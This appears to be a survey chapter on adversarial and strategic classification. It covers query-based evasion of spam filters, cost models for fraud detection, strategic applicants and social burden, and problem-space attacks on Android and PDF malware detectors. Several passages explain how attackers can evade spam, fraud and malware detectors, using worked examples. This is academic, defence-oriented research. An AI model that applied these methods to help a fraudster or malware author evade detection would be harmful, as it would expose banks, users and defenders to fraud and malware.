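For features that vary continuously, Lowd and Meek's attacker changes the blocked message into the passing one, one feature at a time. At some point the decision flips, and the feature that flips it must have a nonzero weight. Binary search on that feature brings the message close to the boundary. The attacker then uses line searches like those in the bank example to find the feature with the best ratio of weight to price. Changing only that feature can bring the attacker within any chosen percentage of the minimum cost.

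Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears, rule out small steps. Even working out whether a given feature can ever affect the decision is NP-hard. Lowd and Meek nevertheless proved that an attacker can find an evasion costing at most twice the minimum if every change has the same price. The attacker begins with the passing message, treats every difference from the ideal spam message as an edit, and repeats two steps:

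1. Undo any edit that the message can pass without.
2. Replace any two edits with a single new one, if the message still passes.

Suppose the score must fall by 6 and the current edits lower it by 3, 2, 2 and 1. The attacker can undo the edit worth 1, which leaves a drop of 7. If another edit is worth 4, it can replace the two worth 2, leaving two edits instead of the original four. The attacker sees only whether each trial message passes, not these numbers. When neither step works any longer, the number of edits is at most twice the minimum. If a solution with fewer than half as many edits existed, its most effective edit would lower the score by more than the two weakest current edits combined, and the second step would have found that swap.

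Lowd and Meek tried an optimised version of this method on two linear filters, naive Bayes and a maximum entropy model, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that their recipients had labelled. The attacker could add or obscure any of 23,000 English words, at a cost of 1 per word. Half of the successful attacks on naive Bayes changed 23 words or fewer, and half of those on the maximum entropy filter changed 10 or fewer. For both filters, the median cost was within 17% of the minimum and the worst result was 50% above it, which is within the method's guarantee of at most twice the minimum.

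The attack was less practical in the number of test messages it needed, with a median of 261,000 against naive Bayes and 119,000 against the maximum entropy filter. Limiting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words cut these figures to 25,000 and 10,000, while the median cost rose only to 34 and 12 words. Lowd and Meek had designed the method for ease of analysis and expected a spammer with knowledge of the field to need far fewer tests. The figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the filter's decision, which made up 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against the maximum entropy filter.

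### Beyond linear filters

Nelson and colleagues extended the guarantee to classifiers where either the blocked inputs or the passing inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. These classifiers include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that pass everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour.

If the blocked set is convex and each feature has a fixed cost per unit of change, the inputs that cost at most C form a diamond around the source input. Each corner raises or lowers a single feature by as much as C allows, so D features give 2D corners. If the classifier blocks every corner, it must block the whole diamond, and no evasion costs C or less. If a corner passes, the attacker has an evasion at cost C. The attacker can repeat the test at higher and lower values of C until the cost of the evasion found is close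 enough to the minimum.

In the bank's fraud detector example, the source payment scores 9 and the threshold is 6. Changing the card rating costs 10 dollars per unit, while changing the email domain or device rating costs 1 dollar per unit. With 1.40 dollars, the fraudster can lower the card rating by 0.14, the email rating by 1.4 or the device rating by 1.4. These changes reduce the score to 8.58, 6.2 and 7.6 respectively, and raising a rating increases the score, so no evasion costs 1.40 dollars or less. With 1.60 dollars, the fraudster can lower the email rating by 1.6, which reduces the score to 5.8, and the payment clears. (This assumes that ratings can go below zero.) The minimum cost of evasion is therefore between 1.40 and 1.60 dollars, and the fraudster has learned this without working out any of the detector's weights.

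For 100 features and 16 rounds of narrowing, testing all the corners takes at most 3,200 queries. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, also give a refined version that searches a few steps along one feature before checking the rest. It needs at most 1,816 queries in the same case. A feature that the attacker cannot change drops out of the search.

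If the passing set is the convex one, the lowest-cost evasion may lie between corners, and the attacker has to explore the set with random walks. The number of queries grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features. For 100 features that is ten billion queries, before constants and logarithmic factors, so the guarantee means little in practice.

Measuring changes by Euclidean length makes the attacker's problem much harder when the blocked set is convex. The inputs within a given L2 distance form a ball, which has no corners, so the attacker may have to probe its surface in an enormous number of directions. Nelson and colleagues' lower bound implies that, with 100 features, an attacker needs more than 10^37 queries in the worst case to come within 10% of the smallest L2 change. An attacker who gets only yes-or-no answers could therefore be unable to find a near-minimal L2 change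 but still find a near-minimal priced change in a few thousand queries.

All these results assume that the attacker can submit any combination of feature values and get a reliable answer. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker may know only some of the features, receive noisy answers, and have to write an actual email that produces the desired values.

### Cost in place of imperceptibility

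Kireev and colleagues argue for a return to cost-based models for tabular data, which consist of records with distinct fields, such as a payment's amount and the device that sent it. They object to judging changes to such records by imperceptibility, first because the idea is poorly defined. It is unclear whether raising a payment from $200 to $201 or switching from an Android phone to an iPhone counts as imperceptible.

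The norm of a change depends on how the defender encodes each field, so it isn't a reliable measure of the attacker's cost. A common encoding gives every type of device its own entry, with a 1 for the device used and 0 for the rest. Any switch of device then has an L2 length of √2, or about 1.41, whatever the new phone costs. The one-dollar increase has a length of 1 if the amount is in dollars and 0.001 if it is in thousands of dollars. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) notes that attack algorithms must therefore either severely restrict changes to categories or allow disproportionately large changes elsewhere.

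A perturbation with a small norm can still change what a record means. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani et al., 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the example of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from employed to unemployed. Changing one field is the smallest possible change in L0, but the applicant is now a greater risk and the bank may be right to refuse the loan.

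Kireev and colleagues' second objection is that imperceptibility may be irrelevant even when it can be defined. Suppose a fraudster raises a payment from $200 to $2,000 and the detector clears it. Anyone comparing the two payments would notice the difference, but the bank has only the second one, and it stands to lose ten times as much. A test limited to imperceptible changes would miss this attack. Kireev and colleagues would instead consider what the change costs the fraudster and what it brings in.

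Other researchers have tried to keep imperceptibility as a criterion by redefining it. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) proposes seven properties that an imperceptible change to a record should have, and *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* looks for changes that keep a record close to the distribution of real data. This approach makes sense when someone checks the records. As Dyrmishi and colleagues observe, a stated income that does not fit the applicant's job could raise suspicion during a review, even if it fools the model.

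A cost model can include this risk without making it an absolute limit. Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected loss from detection from the attacker's gain. If an odd-looking $2,000 payment has a 5% chance of being stopped by a reviewer, the fraudster's expected gain falls by $100, to $1,900. The attack is still profitable if the disguise costs less than $1,900. If nobody reviews payments, looking odd doesn't reduce the expected gain, and a rule that considered only normal-looking records would miss attacks the fraudster could easily afford.

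Pricing each feature change loses the common scale that makes image benchmarks useful, because a budget of $20 at one bank is hard to compare with a budget of 20 words for a spammer. Kireev and colleagues reply that norm limits also require judgement, because someone has to use knowledge of the field to decide how large a change to allow.

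## The case for treating manipulators as self-interested applicants

Spammers and card thieves weigh the cost of a disguise against the gain from it. Strategic classification applies the same reasoning to everyone a classifier judges, including the many loan applicants, students and job seekers who deserve the decision they want. These people want a good outcome for themselves and don't care about the model's error rate. When a qualified applicant gets a good outcome, the model has made no error.

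### The designer moves first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model. One example is school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school well, but parents who learned that a school counted books could fill an attic with unread ones. Since a classifier is hard to keep secret, Hardt and colleagues look for classifiers that work even when everyone knows them.

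Their model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which answers +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Contestant, whose true input is x, then submits the best response:

> the x' that maximises f(x') − c(x, x').

Jury's payoff is the share of people for whom the decision on x' matches the correct label of the original x. Contestant gains 2 from being accepted instead of rejected, so it manipulates only if it can reach an accepted input at a cost below 2. Jury knows the cost function, so it can work out every response in advance and choose f accordingly. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, by contrast, the defender repaired the filter only after the spammer had adapted to it.

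Finding Jury's best classifier is NP-hard in general, even approximately. It becomes easy when costs are separable, meaning that c(x, x') = max{0, c₂(x') − c₁(x)} for some functions c₁ and c₂. For example, the cost of having more books is the price of the extra ones. Any two inputs with equal c₂ cost Contestant the same to reach, so accepting one of them has the same effect as accepting both. Jury can therefore set a cut-off on c₂ alone and use labelled examples to find the best one.

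Separable costs are a strong assumption. Sundaram and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, at least one of any two inputs can be changed into the other at no cost. If one student has high test scores and few activities, and another has low scores and many activities, at least one of them could match the other at no cost.

### A cut-off at 600 points

Suppose that applicants with a credit score of at least 600 repay their loans and the rest do not, so a bank sets its cut-off at 600. Raising a score costs 2 dollars per point and has no effect on repayment. If a loan is worth $100 to each applicant, nobody will buy more than 50 points. Everyone from 550 up therefore gets a loan, including the unqualified people between 550 and 600. (Someone at exactly 550 breaks even. Hardt and colleagues assume that such a person stays put, while Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2020), in *The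 Strategic Perceptron*, assume that they move, as this example does.)

The bank can anticipate this and raise the cut-off to 650. An applicant at 599 now needs 51 more points, which would cost $102, so they give up. An applicant at 600 pays $100 and gets the loan. All the bank's decisions are correct again, but the applicant at 600 was already qualified and has spent the loan's entire value to get it. Someone at 620 pays $60, and only people at 650 or above pay nothing.

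Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average of these costs the social burden:

> social burden = average, over people who deserve acceptance, of the lowest cost at which each can get it.

If qualified applicants' scores are spread evenly from 600 to 700, the bank has these options, among others:

| Cut-off | Unqualified applicants who get loans | Social burden |
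|---|---|---|
| 600 | Those from 550 up | $0 |
| 625 | Those from 575 up | $6.25 |
| 650 | None | $25 |

The second 25 points keep out no more scores than the first 25, but they account for three quarters of the burden.

Milli and colleagues prove that this kind of trade-off holds generally if looking more likely to be qualified always costs more and looking less likely costs nothing. Under that assumption, any classifier amounts to a cut-off on the probability that a person is qualified. Being more accurate than the best ordinary classifier requires a higher cut-off. Since some people at every level are qualified, raising the cut-off always makes acceptance more costly for some of them. They recommend weighing this burden against accuracy. A university might, for example, drop an entrance test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars and barely improves its choices.

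### When groups pay different prices

Some people can manipulate more cheaply than others. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) gives the example of courses that raise students' test scores without making them better prepared for college. Wealthier families can buy more of these courses.

Suppose members of group A pay 2 dollars per point, as before, but members of group B pay 4 dollars and so can afford only 25 points. To undo manipulation, the bank must set the cut-off at the highest score that someone with a true score of 600 can afford, which is 650 for group A and 625 for group B. If it has to use the same cut-off for both groups, it must compromise. At 640, it lends to unqualified members of A with true scores of 590 or more and rejects qualified members of B with true scores below 615. Hu and colleagues prove that under every sensible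 compromise, all the wrong acceptances are in the group with lower costs and all the wrong rejections are in the other.

Subsidies can make matters worse. Suppose the bank chose 625 because it mainly wanted to avoid wrong rejections, and then offered to pay half of group B's costs. Both groups now pay 2 dollars per point, so the bank raises the cut-off to 650 and makes no errors. But a qualified member of B at 620, who used to pay $20, now pays $60, and one at 630 pays $40 instead of nothing. Qualified members of A below 650 also pay more, and the unqualified ones lose their loans, so only the bank gains. Hu and colleagues show that such cases can arise in their model. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) reaches a more hopeful result for subsidies that cover only genuine improvement. As the subsidy approaches the full cost, the burden on both groups and the gap between them fall to zero.

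Groups can also differ in their scores. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the cut-off therefore widened the gap in burden even when everyone faced the same cost to gain a point.

Common fairness rules do not necessarily close such gaps. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, show that a classifier can accept equal shares of two groups while manipulation is still harder for one of them. They also defend some manipulation as a way to correct wrong decisions. For example, Black activists reword inoffensive posts that moderation software would otherwise suppress, and a classifier that resisted this would only make its mistakes harder to correct.

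### How applicants differ from adversaries

An adversary who wants the bank to make errors, and who can shift any score by up to 50 points, will lower qualified applicants' scores as readily as raise unqualified ones. With the cut-off at 600, anyone between 550 and 650 can get the wrong decision. Raising it to 650 protects the bank against unqualified applicants but puts every qualified applicant below 700 at risk. Any cut-off between 550 and 650 leaves a 100-point band exposed, so if scores are evenly spread, moving it within that range doesn't change how many applicants are at risk. Against self-interested applicants, raising the cut-off from 600 to 650 removed every error.

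The bank does better against applicants because they all move towards acceptance. Qualified applicants who move do not reduce accuracy, and the higher cut-off relies on their moving. The limit of 50 points follows from the applicants' gain and costs, whereas in norm-bounded work researchers choose ε themselves.

This advantage disappears if only dishonest people manipulate. Honest cardholders don't disguise their payments, so a bank that demanded safer-looking payments would block many genuine ones. The advantage also depends on everyone wanting the same decision. Sundaram and colleagues let preferences differ, and an adversary in their model corresponds to a population in which qualified people want to be rejected.

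### Between ordinary and worst-case training

Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, study self-interested adversaries in image classification. Their adversary can make the same changes as a norm-bounded one but gains only from certain errors. For example, someone who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic may care which sign the classifier mistakes a stop sign for.

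The defender lists the goals that an opponent might plausibly have and trains against the most damaging one:

> minimise over f the maximum over u in U of the average loss on x + δᵤ.

Here u is a possible goal, U is the defender's list of such goals, and δᵤ is the permitted change that best serves u. Strategic training ranges from ordinary adversarial training, when U contains every possible goal, to training on unaltered images, when the opponent has nothing to gain.

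On CIFAR-10, one of the datasets used in the experiments, a network with ordinary training correctly classified 93.1% of unaltered images. An adversarially trained network correctly classified 79.8% of unaltered images and 45.5% under worst-case attack. Ehrenberg and colleagues also tested the adversarially trained network against opponents who gained from only one wrong answer per class. Its accuracy averaged 69.9% and ranged from 59.8% to 77.3%, depending on which answers the opponent wanted. Training against the opponent's actual goal improved accuracy by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, with the largest gains against the weakest opponents.

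They also tested a defender with vaguer knowledge. CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles, and this defender knows only whether the opponent wants errors within a category, such as a dog labelled as a cat, or across categories, such as a dog labelled as a truck. The table gives accuracy in percent for one network design.

| Training | Unaltered images | Opponent wants errors within a category | Opponent wants errors across categories | Worst-case adversary |
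|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Strategic, within a category | 78.9 | 52.5 | not reported | 40.7 |
| Strategic, across categories | 85.1 | not reported | 73.4 | 33.4 |
| Adversarial | 79.8 | 49.6 | 67.4 | 45.5 |

Knowing that the opponent wants errors across categories improves performance by 6 points under attack and 5.3 points on unaltered images. Knowing that the opponent wants errors within a category helps less, because worst-case attacks mostly produce such errors anyway. Guessing the opponent's goal wrong does a lot of harm, since the network trained for errors across categories does 12.1 points worse than the adversarially trained one against a worst-case adversary. These opponents also face no penalty for changes within the norm limit, so the experiments test the effect of incentives but not of manipulation costs.

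### Training on anticipated responses

*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2021) accounts for both what people gain from a positive decision and what it costs them to change their inputs. It trains the classifier on each person's best response and updates those responses as the classifier changes. The responses can shift abruptly. If a positive decision is worth a change of at most 50 points, an applicant who needs 49 makes the full change, while one who needs 51 does nothing. Levanon and Rosenfeld therefore replace the yes-or-no decision with a smooth curve when they calculate responses, so that the training algorithm can estimate how a small change in the classifier would alter them.

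They tested the method on data about users of a Brazilian social network, half of them spammers, which Hardt and colleagues had also used. An ordinary classifier was 81% accurate when nobody manipulated their inputs. When users manipulated their inputs in response to the classifier, its accuracy fell to about 54%, little better than guessing. A classifier trained to anticipate this manipulation reached about 80%.

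The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues reached about 69% accuracy at best. It assumes linear costs, under which some moves cost nothing, whereas the simulated users' costs also included a term for the squared distance they moved. As this term grew, its accuracy fell to 50%. The new method reached 80%, but it was given the users' exact costs, so this result shows what a defender could achieve with that knowledge.

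Levanon and Rosenfeld also added a penalty for social burden to the training objective. On credit card default data, a mild penalty greatly reduced the burden with little or no loss of accuracy. This is possible because several classifiers can be about equally accurate. If nobody in the bank example scored between 560 and 620, cut-offs of 611 and 670 would both give perfect accuracy, but only the higher one would burden qualified applicants. The trade-off that Milli and colleagues proved does not rule this out, because they assumed that some people at every level are qualified.

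### Gaming and real improvement

In the bank example, buying points never makes anyone more likely to repay, but in practice some changes that people make to satisfy a classifier also make them better qualified. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, consider a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Rewarding contributions produces better engineers if contributing builds skill, but only more contributions if skilled people simply tend to contribute more. In both cases, the company's records would show that contributors are more skilled.

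Miller and colleagues define the improvement due to a classifier as the average true label after people respond to it minus the average before. The classifier encourages improvement if this difference is positive, and gaming otherwise. Checking which features the classifier uses is not enough to determine which one it encourages. A test score does not cause skill, but a classifier that rewards high scores can still make people more skilled if studying the subject is the easiest way to raise their scores.

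They prove that finding a classifier that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause which, because any reliable method for the first task could be used for the second. It is also at least as hard to construct the kind of cost functions that Milli and colleagues assume, in which better prospects always cost more. A designer who relies on their trade-off therefore needs causal knowledge too.

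Much of the later research concerns how to encourage improvement, while *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) concentrates on accuracy. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) examines both. Its example is a bank that knows applicants' income, which affects repayment, and their education, which might predict repayment only because family background affects both education and repayment.

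Suppose everyone who earns at least $50,000 repays and nobody below $30,000 does. In between, repayment depends on family support that the bank cannot see. Some people below $50,000 would repay, but a bank that requires that income and ignores education makes no errors if a loan is worth enough for applicants to raise their income by up to $20,000. Everyone in the uncertain range then reaches $50,000 and repays. If education also counted, some applicants might find it easier to take a course than to get a better job, and get loans they could not repay.

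Góis and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the income-only rule still makes no errors however much the budgets grow. In norm-bounded work, by contrast, a larger ε can only make the defender's task harder. The proof requires the uncertain range to be limited and applicants' budgets to be large enough for them to leave it. Without a limited range, a classifier that uses only causal features still has bounded loss after people adapt, while the loss of one that uses every feature can be arbitrarily large. Ignoring the non-causal features also discards information, which is a real disadvantage when people adapt little. In simulations, the best classifier gave the non-causal feature less weight as budgets grew, and eventually none.

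Applicants may benefit as well. Someone who takes out a loan they cannot repay may later lose their home. If this loss is large enough, applicants as a group are better off with a bank that anticipates manipulation and steers them towards real improvement. Most of the evidence comes from synthetic data.

### Applicants who do not respond exactly

All these models except the behavioural ones assume that people find their best response, which Milli and colleagues concede is unlikely. People gradually learn how a classifier works. Self-published romance authors, for example, used private chat groups to trade advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Milli and colleagues suggest that a designer could raise the cut-off slowly as this knowledge spreads.

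*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) builds people's misjudgements into the model. It draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and give small probabilities too much weight. A classifier designed for exact best responses can fail when people choose this way.

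Lv and colleagues call the first failure over-defence. By default, losses in their model weigh 2.25 times as much as gains. If applicants in the bank example felt costs this strongly, each point would seem to cost $4.50, and they would buy at most 22 points. With a cut-off of 650, the bank would turn away qualified people with scores from 600 to 627. The second failure, under-defence, occurs when people manipulate more than they should. An unqualified applicant at 590 who overvalued the loan at $120 would buy 60 points and get the loan.

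In tests on six datasets, a classifier designed for exact best responses lost 5.5 to 8.4 points of accuracy when simulated applicants had such biases. Lv and colleagues' classifier was 9.1 to 12.9 points more accurate against the same applicants. When applicants responded exactly, its accuracy ranged from 3.2 points lower to 1 point higher than the other classifier's.

Since the simulated applicants had the kinds of bias that the new classifier assumes, these results show the harm done by a wrong model of behaviour but don't show how real applicants behave. Lv and colleagues propose estimating the biases from records of people's features before and after manipulation. A bank would struggle to collect such records because it usually sees only the final application.

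## The case for counting only changes to real objects

A malware author edits a program and a phisher edits a web page, and the defender's software then computes the features. In the three views so far, manipulation is instead a change from one feature vector to another. Security researchers call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of vectors the feature space. Many of them argue that an evasion should count only if the attacker could build a working object that produces the altered vector.

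### Feature vectors without files

Suppose a PDF malware detector uses two features, the size of the file and whether it contains a certain harmless object. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that adding an object makes a file larger. An algorithm that edits the feature vector directly can add the object while reducing the size, but the attacker may have no practical way to make such a file. The size of a change to the vector is also a poor guide to whether the malware still works. Removing one JavaScript tag is a tiny change that may disable the attack, while inserting many instructions that do nothing is a large change that leaves it intact.

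The inverse feature-mapping problem is the difficulty of finding a real object that matches a given feature vector. Software can easily compute a vector from a file, but a given vector may match many files or none, and there is usually no formula for finding a matching file. Someone attacking an image classifier largely avoids the problem because they can set each pixel separately.

A single real edit can also change many features. Someone who adds a system call to an Android app has to supply valid parameters and import the code that the call depends on, and these additions may have features of their own. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call these side-effect features. If z is the original app, x its feature vector, T a series of edits and φ the software that computes features, then

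> φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η contains the side effects.

Suppose a linear detector flags any app that scores above 0, and a malicious app scores 3. Adding a feature with a weight of −4 should lower the score to −1. But if the code for that feature also needs two permissions with weights of 0.8 each, the score is 0.6 and the detector still flags the app. Side effects can also help the attacker, but attackers usually can't calculate them in advance, which is another reason to aim well past the threshold.

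### Four conditions for a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues require anyone designing an attack to specify four things:

1. Available transformations are the edits the attacker can make automatically. An attacker might be able to add code to a program, for example, but not remove any.
2. Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does its job. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so the framework uses a set of tests that both versions must pass.
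3. Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Researchers often have to ask people, as Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, did with evasive phishing pages.
4. Robustness to preprocessing means that the alteration survives steps such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

In image research, a norm limit enforces both the second and third conditions, but there is no equivalent limit for programs. In terms of cost functions, any edit that breaks one of the four conditions has infinite cost.

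Pierazzi and colleagues applied the framework to DREBIN, a linear detector of Android malware, and to Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly to force an attacker to change more features. Their simulated attacker knew each model completely and added code from harmless apps to malicious ones. They produced an evasive version of every malicious app that each detector had caught, except for apps that their editing software failed to process. They designed the edits to preserve the malicious behaviour and checked that the altered apps installed and started, but could not test every function.

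Evading Sec-SVM meant changing more than 50 features on average, but the attack still usually took less than two minutes per app. Counting changed features had therefore made the hardened detector look safer than it was. Sec-SVM also caught less unaltered malware, detecting 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, compared with 5,330 for DREBIN.

### Training on vectors, testing on files

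Even if feature-space attacks are unrealistic, training against them might still protect a model from real ones. Tong and colleagues tested this on four PDF malware detectors. SL2013 and Hidost use a file's structure, meaning the paths that connect its objects. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses content and metadata such as keyword counts. One version keeps the numerical values, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

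For the realistic attack they used EvadeML, a program that repeatedly inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a malicious PDF, guided by the detector's score. It runs each new version in a sandbox, an isolated test system, to check that the malware still works. The feature-space attack instead looks for the vector x' that minimises

> f(x') + λ × ‖x' − x‖₂²,

where f is the detector's score for maliciousness and λ sets how heavily changes count. For yes-or-no features, the squared length is simply the number of features changed, so every change has the same price.

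Tong and colleagues retrained the detectors on successful evasions of one kind or the other, over several rounds. They then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious PDFs kept out of training. The table shows the percentage that EvadeML failed to disguise.

| Detector | Original | Trained on vectors | Trained on vectors, conserved features fixed | Trained on EvadeML's files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
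| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2 | 100 | not applicable | 96 |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Training on vectors fully protected both versions of PDFRate, but EvadeML could still disguise 38% of the files against SL2013 and 30% against Hidost. The retrained detectors also caught less unaltered malware when they had to keep false alarms very rare. Even without retraining, converting PDFRate's numeric features to yes-or-no values raised its robustness from 2% to 100%.

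### Features the malware needs

Tong and colleagues closed much of the gap for SL2013 and all of it for Hidost by preventing the feature-space attack from changing what they call conserved features. An attacker cannot change one of these features by itself, such as the path to a script that runs when someone opens the document, without breaking the malware. SL2013 has 8 conserved features out of 6,087, Hidost has 7 out of 961, and the yes-or-no version of PDFRate has 4 out of 135.

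Statistics about the training files are not enough to identify conserved features, the ones the malicious function depends on. Some features are strongly associated with malware only because malware authors are lazy, such as whether a PDF names an author, and these are easy to change. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to select eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved, so they developed an algorithm that tests whether the malicious function depends on each feature. Expert judgement was less reliable than this algorithm. Fixing only the features related to JavaScript, the obvious choice, raised SL2013's robustness to 100% but Hidost's to just 53%.

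Conserved features alone do not make a good detector, because harmless files can have some of them too, such as scripts. A version of SL2013 that used only its eight conserved features withstood EvadeML completely, but when Tong and colleagues set it to flag 4% of harmless files, it still missed 11% of the malicious ones.

Training on EvadeML's working files gave good protection against EvadeML but much less against other attacks. MalGAN, which uses neural networks to add features to malware, evaded most of these detectors every time but never evaded detectors trained on feature vectors with conserved features fixed. Another attack hid the conserved features by exploiting a flaw in how one implementation of PDFRate reads files. Robustness fell to 0% for a detector that used only those features and to 30% for the numerical version trained on EvadeML. The yes-or-no version trained on feature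 vectors with conserved features fixed still caught 98%. A likely reason is that a feature-space attack can include combinations of changes that a particular editing tool does not make.

The MalGAN comparison is weaker evidence than the EvadeML results because Tong and colleagues ran it on feature vectors without building the files. They counted it as realistic because MalGAN only adds features, which an attacker could do by adding the matching objects to a file.

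### Payments that change running totals

Fraud detectors use many features that fraudsters cannot edit directly, such as the number of payments a card has made in the past 24 hours. To raise that count from 5 to 12, a fraudster would have to make seven more payments in that period, which would also change other totals. But switching to another stolen card resets every count and total tied to the old one in a single action.

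Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, therefore alter the payment first and then update the features that depend on it. If a card's payments over the past hour total 1,200 and the fraudster cuts the current one from 100 to 50, the total becomes 1,150, and any feature calculated from that total changes too. Shifting a payment in time is harder to simulate because different payments then fall within the period. To save computation, Melo and colleagues estimate the new totals. They use past averages for busy groups, such as all payments to a large shop, and a regression model for groups with few payments.

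They also put prices on the fraudster's actions instead of on the resulting features. After interviewing fraud experts, they set the costs so that making every change to the maximum extent costs 100:

| Change to the payment | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Entirely different card | 49 |

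A different card costs 49 no matter how many totals it resets, but a norm on the detector's features would count every reset. Melo and colleagues describe the figures as illustrative.

Training on these attacks reduced performance on ordinary payments by 4% to 7%. Melo and colleagues found that without such training, moderate attacks reduced performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive attacks left the detector no better than random guessing. The attacks were simulated on real payment data, so the practical benefit of the training depends on how often fraudsters make such changes.

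### How real attackers behave

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics and that researchers overlook this. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The small sample they examined from the rest used tricks that phishers have relied on for decades.

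This evidence cannot show that sophisticated attacks don't happen, and Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof. An incident database contains only attacks that someone noticed and reported. The phishing sample contained only pages near the detector's decision boundary. It would have missed any page the detector passed with high confidence, which is what a careful attacker would aim for.

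Real systems also obstruct attackers who learn by trial and error. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers are meant to stop attacks that rely on many queries. Its response is also delayed. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer, who needed a median of 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes, would struggle against these defenses.

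The number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's cost because it leaves out human effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none included people's time.

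More recent papers disagree about how much it matters whether real attackers use gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detectors, since outsiders can't see the model and the features constrain one another. However, it relies on earlier research by Apruzzese and others for its statement that no known intruder has used gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not compute gradients but assumes that they could try random changes and keep the best ones. If so, a gradient attack in the laboratory is a reasonable stand-in for what they would do. EvadeML supports this argument, since it defeated three of the four original PDF detectors in most cases without using gradients.

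### Cheap attacks on phishing detectors

In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) estimate what an attacker can achieve while spending little. A phishing page is useful only until it appears on a blocklist, and even a page that evades detection earns nothing unless a visitor enters a password or other details. Phishers therefore have little reason to spend much on evasion.

The paper ranks attacks by the access they require, with deeper access costing the attacker more. Any phisher can shorten a page's web address from 40 characters to 20. An attacker who has broken into the detector could instead overwrite the feature that records the address's length. An attacker with access to the last step before the model, after the detector has checked its data, could even set the length to 0, which no real address can have.

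They ran 12 attacks on 18 detectors and repeated everything 50 times with different samples of the data. The attacker who needed the fewest resources could edit only the page, knew some of the features and could not query the detector. These attacks caused statistically significant drops in performance of 3% to 10%, though some detectors showed no significant drop. By contrast, the Android attacker, who succeeded every time, had complete knowledge of the model.

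*SpacePhish* also defends earlier feature-space studies against the criticism by Pierazzi and colleagues, arguing that even feature vectors that no real page could produce are realistic if the attacker can write to the detector's internal data, for example on a hacked computer that runs the detector. But an attacker with that much control could probably change the verdict directly, and most phishers have no such access. A better argument is that many altered vectors correspond to real pages. For example, an address length of 20 is valid whether the attacker changes the feature or the address.

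### When a feature-space test is enough

Pierazzi and colleagues themselves give one of the best arguments for feature-space tests by proving that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding constraints. If no permitted vector fools the model, no real object can either, so the defender doesn't need to build real objects to test it. This conclusion holds only if the permitted vectors include everything that real edits can produce. An earlier Android study capped the attacker at 20 changed features, but evading Sec-SVM took more than 50 on average. A detector could therefore pass a test with that cap and still be evaded by an attack that takes two minutes.

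A model can fail a feature-space test without being vulnerable in practice. Pierazzi and colleagues show that such a failure guarantees that a real attack exists if the attacker can produce any permitted change in the features without side effects. Attackers can usually do this with image files but rarely with programs.

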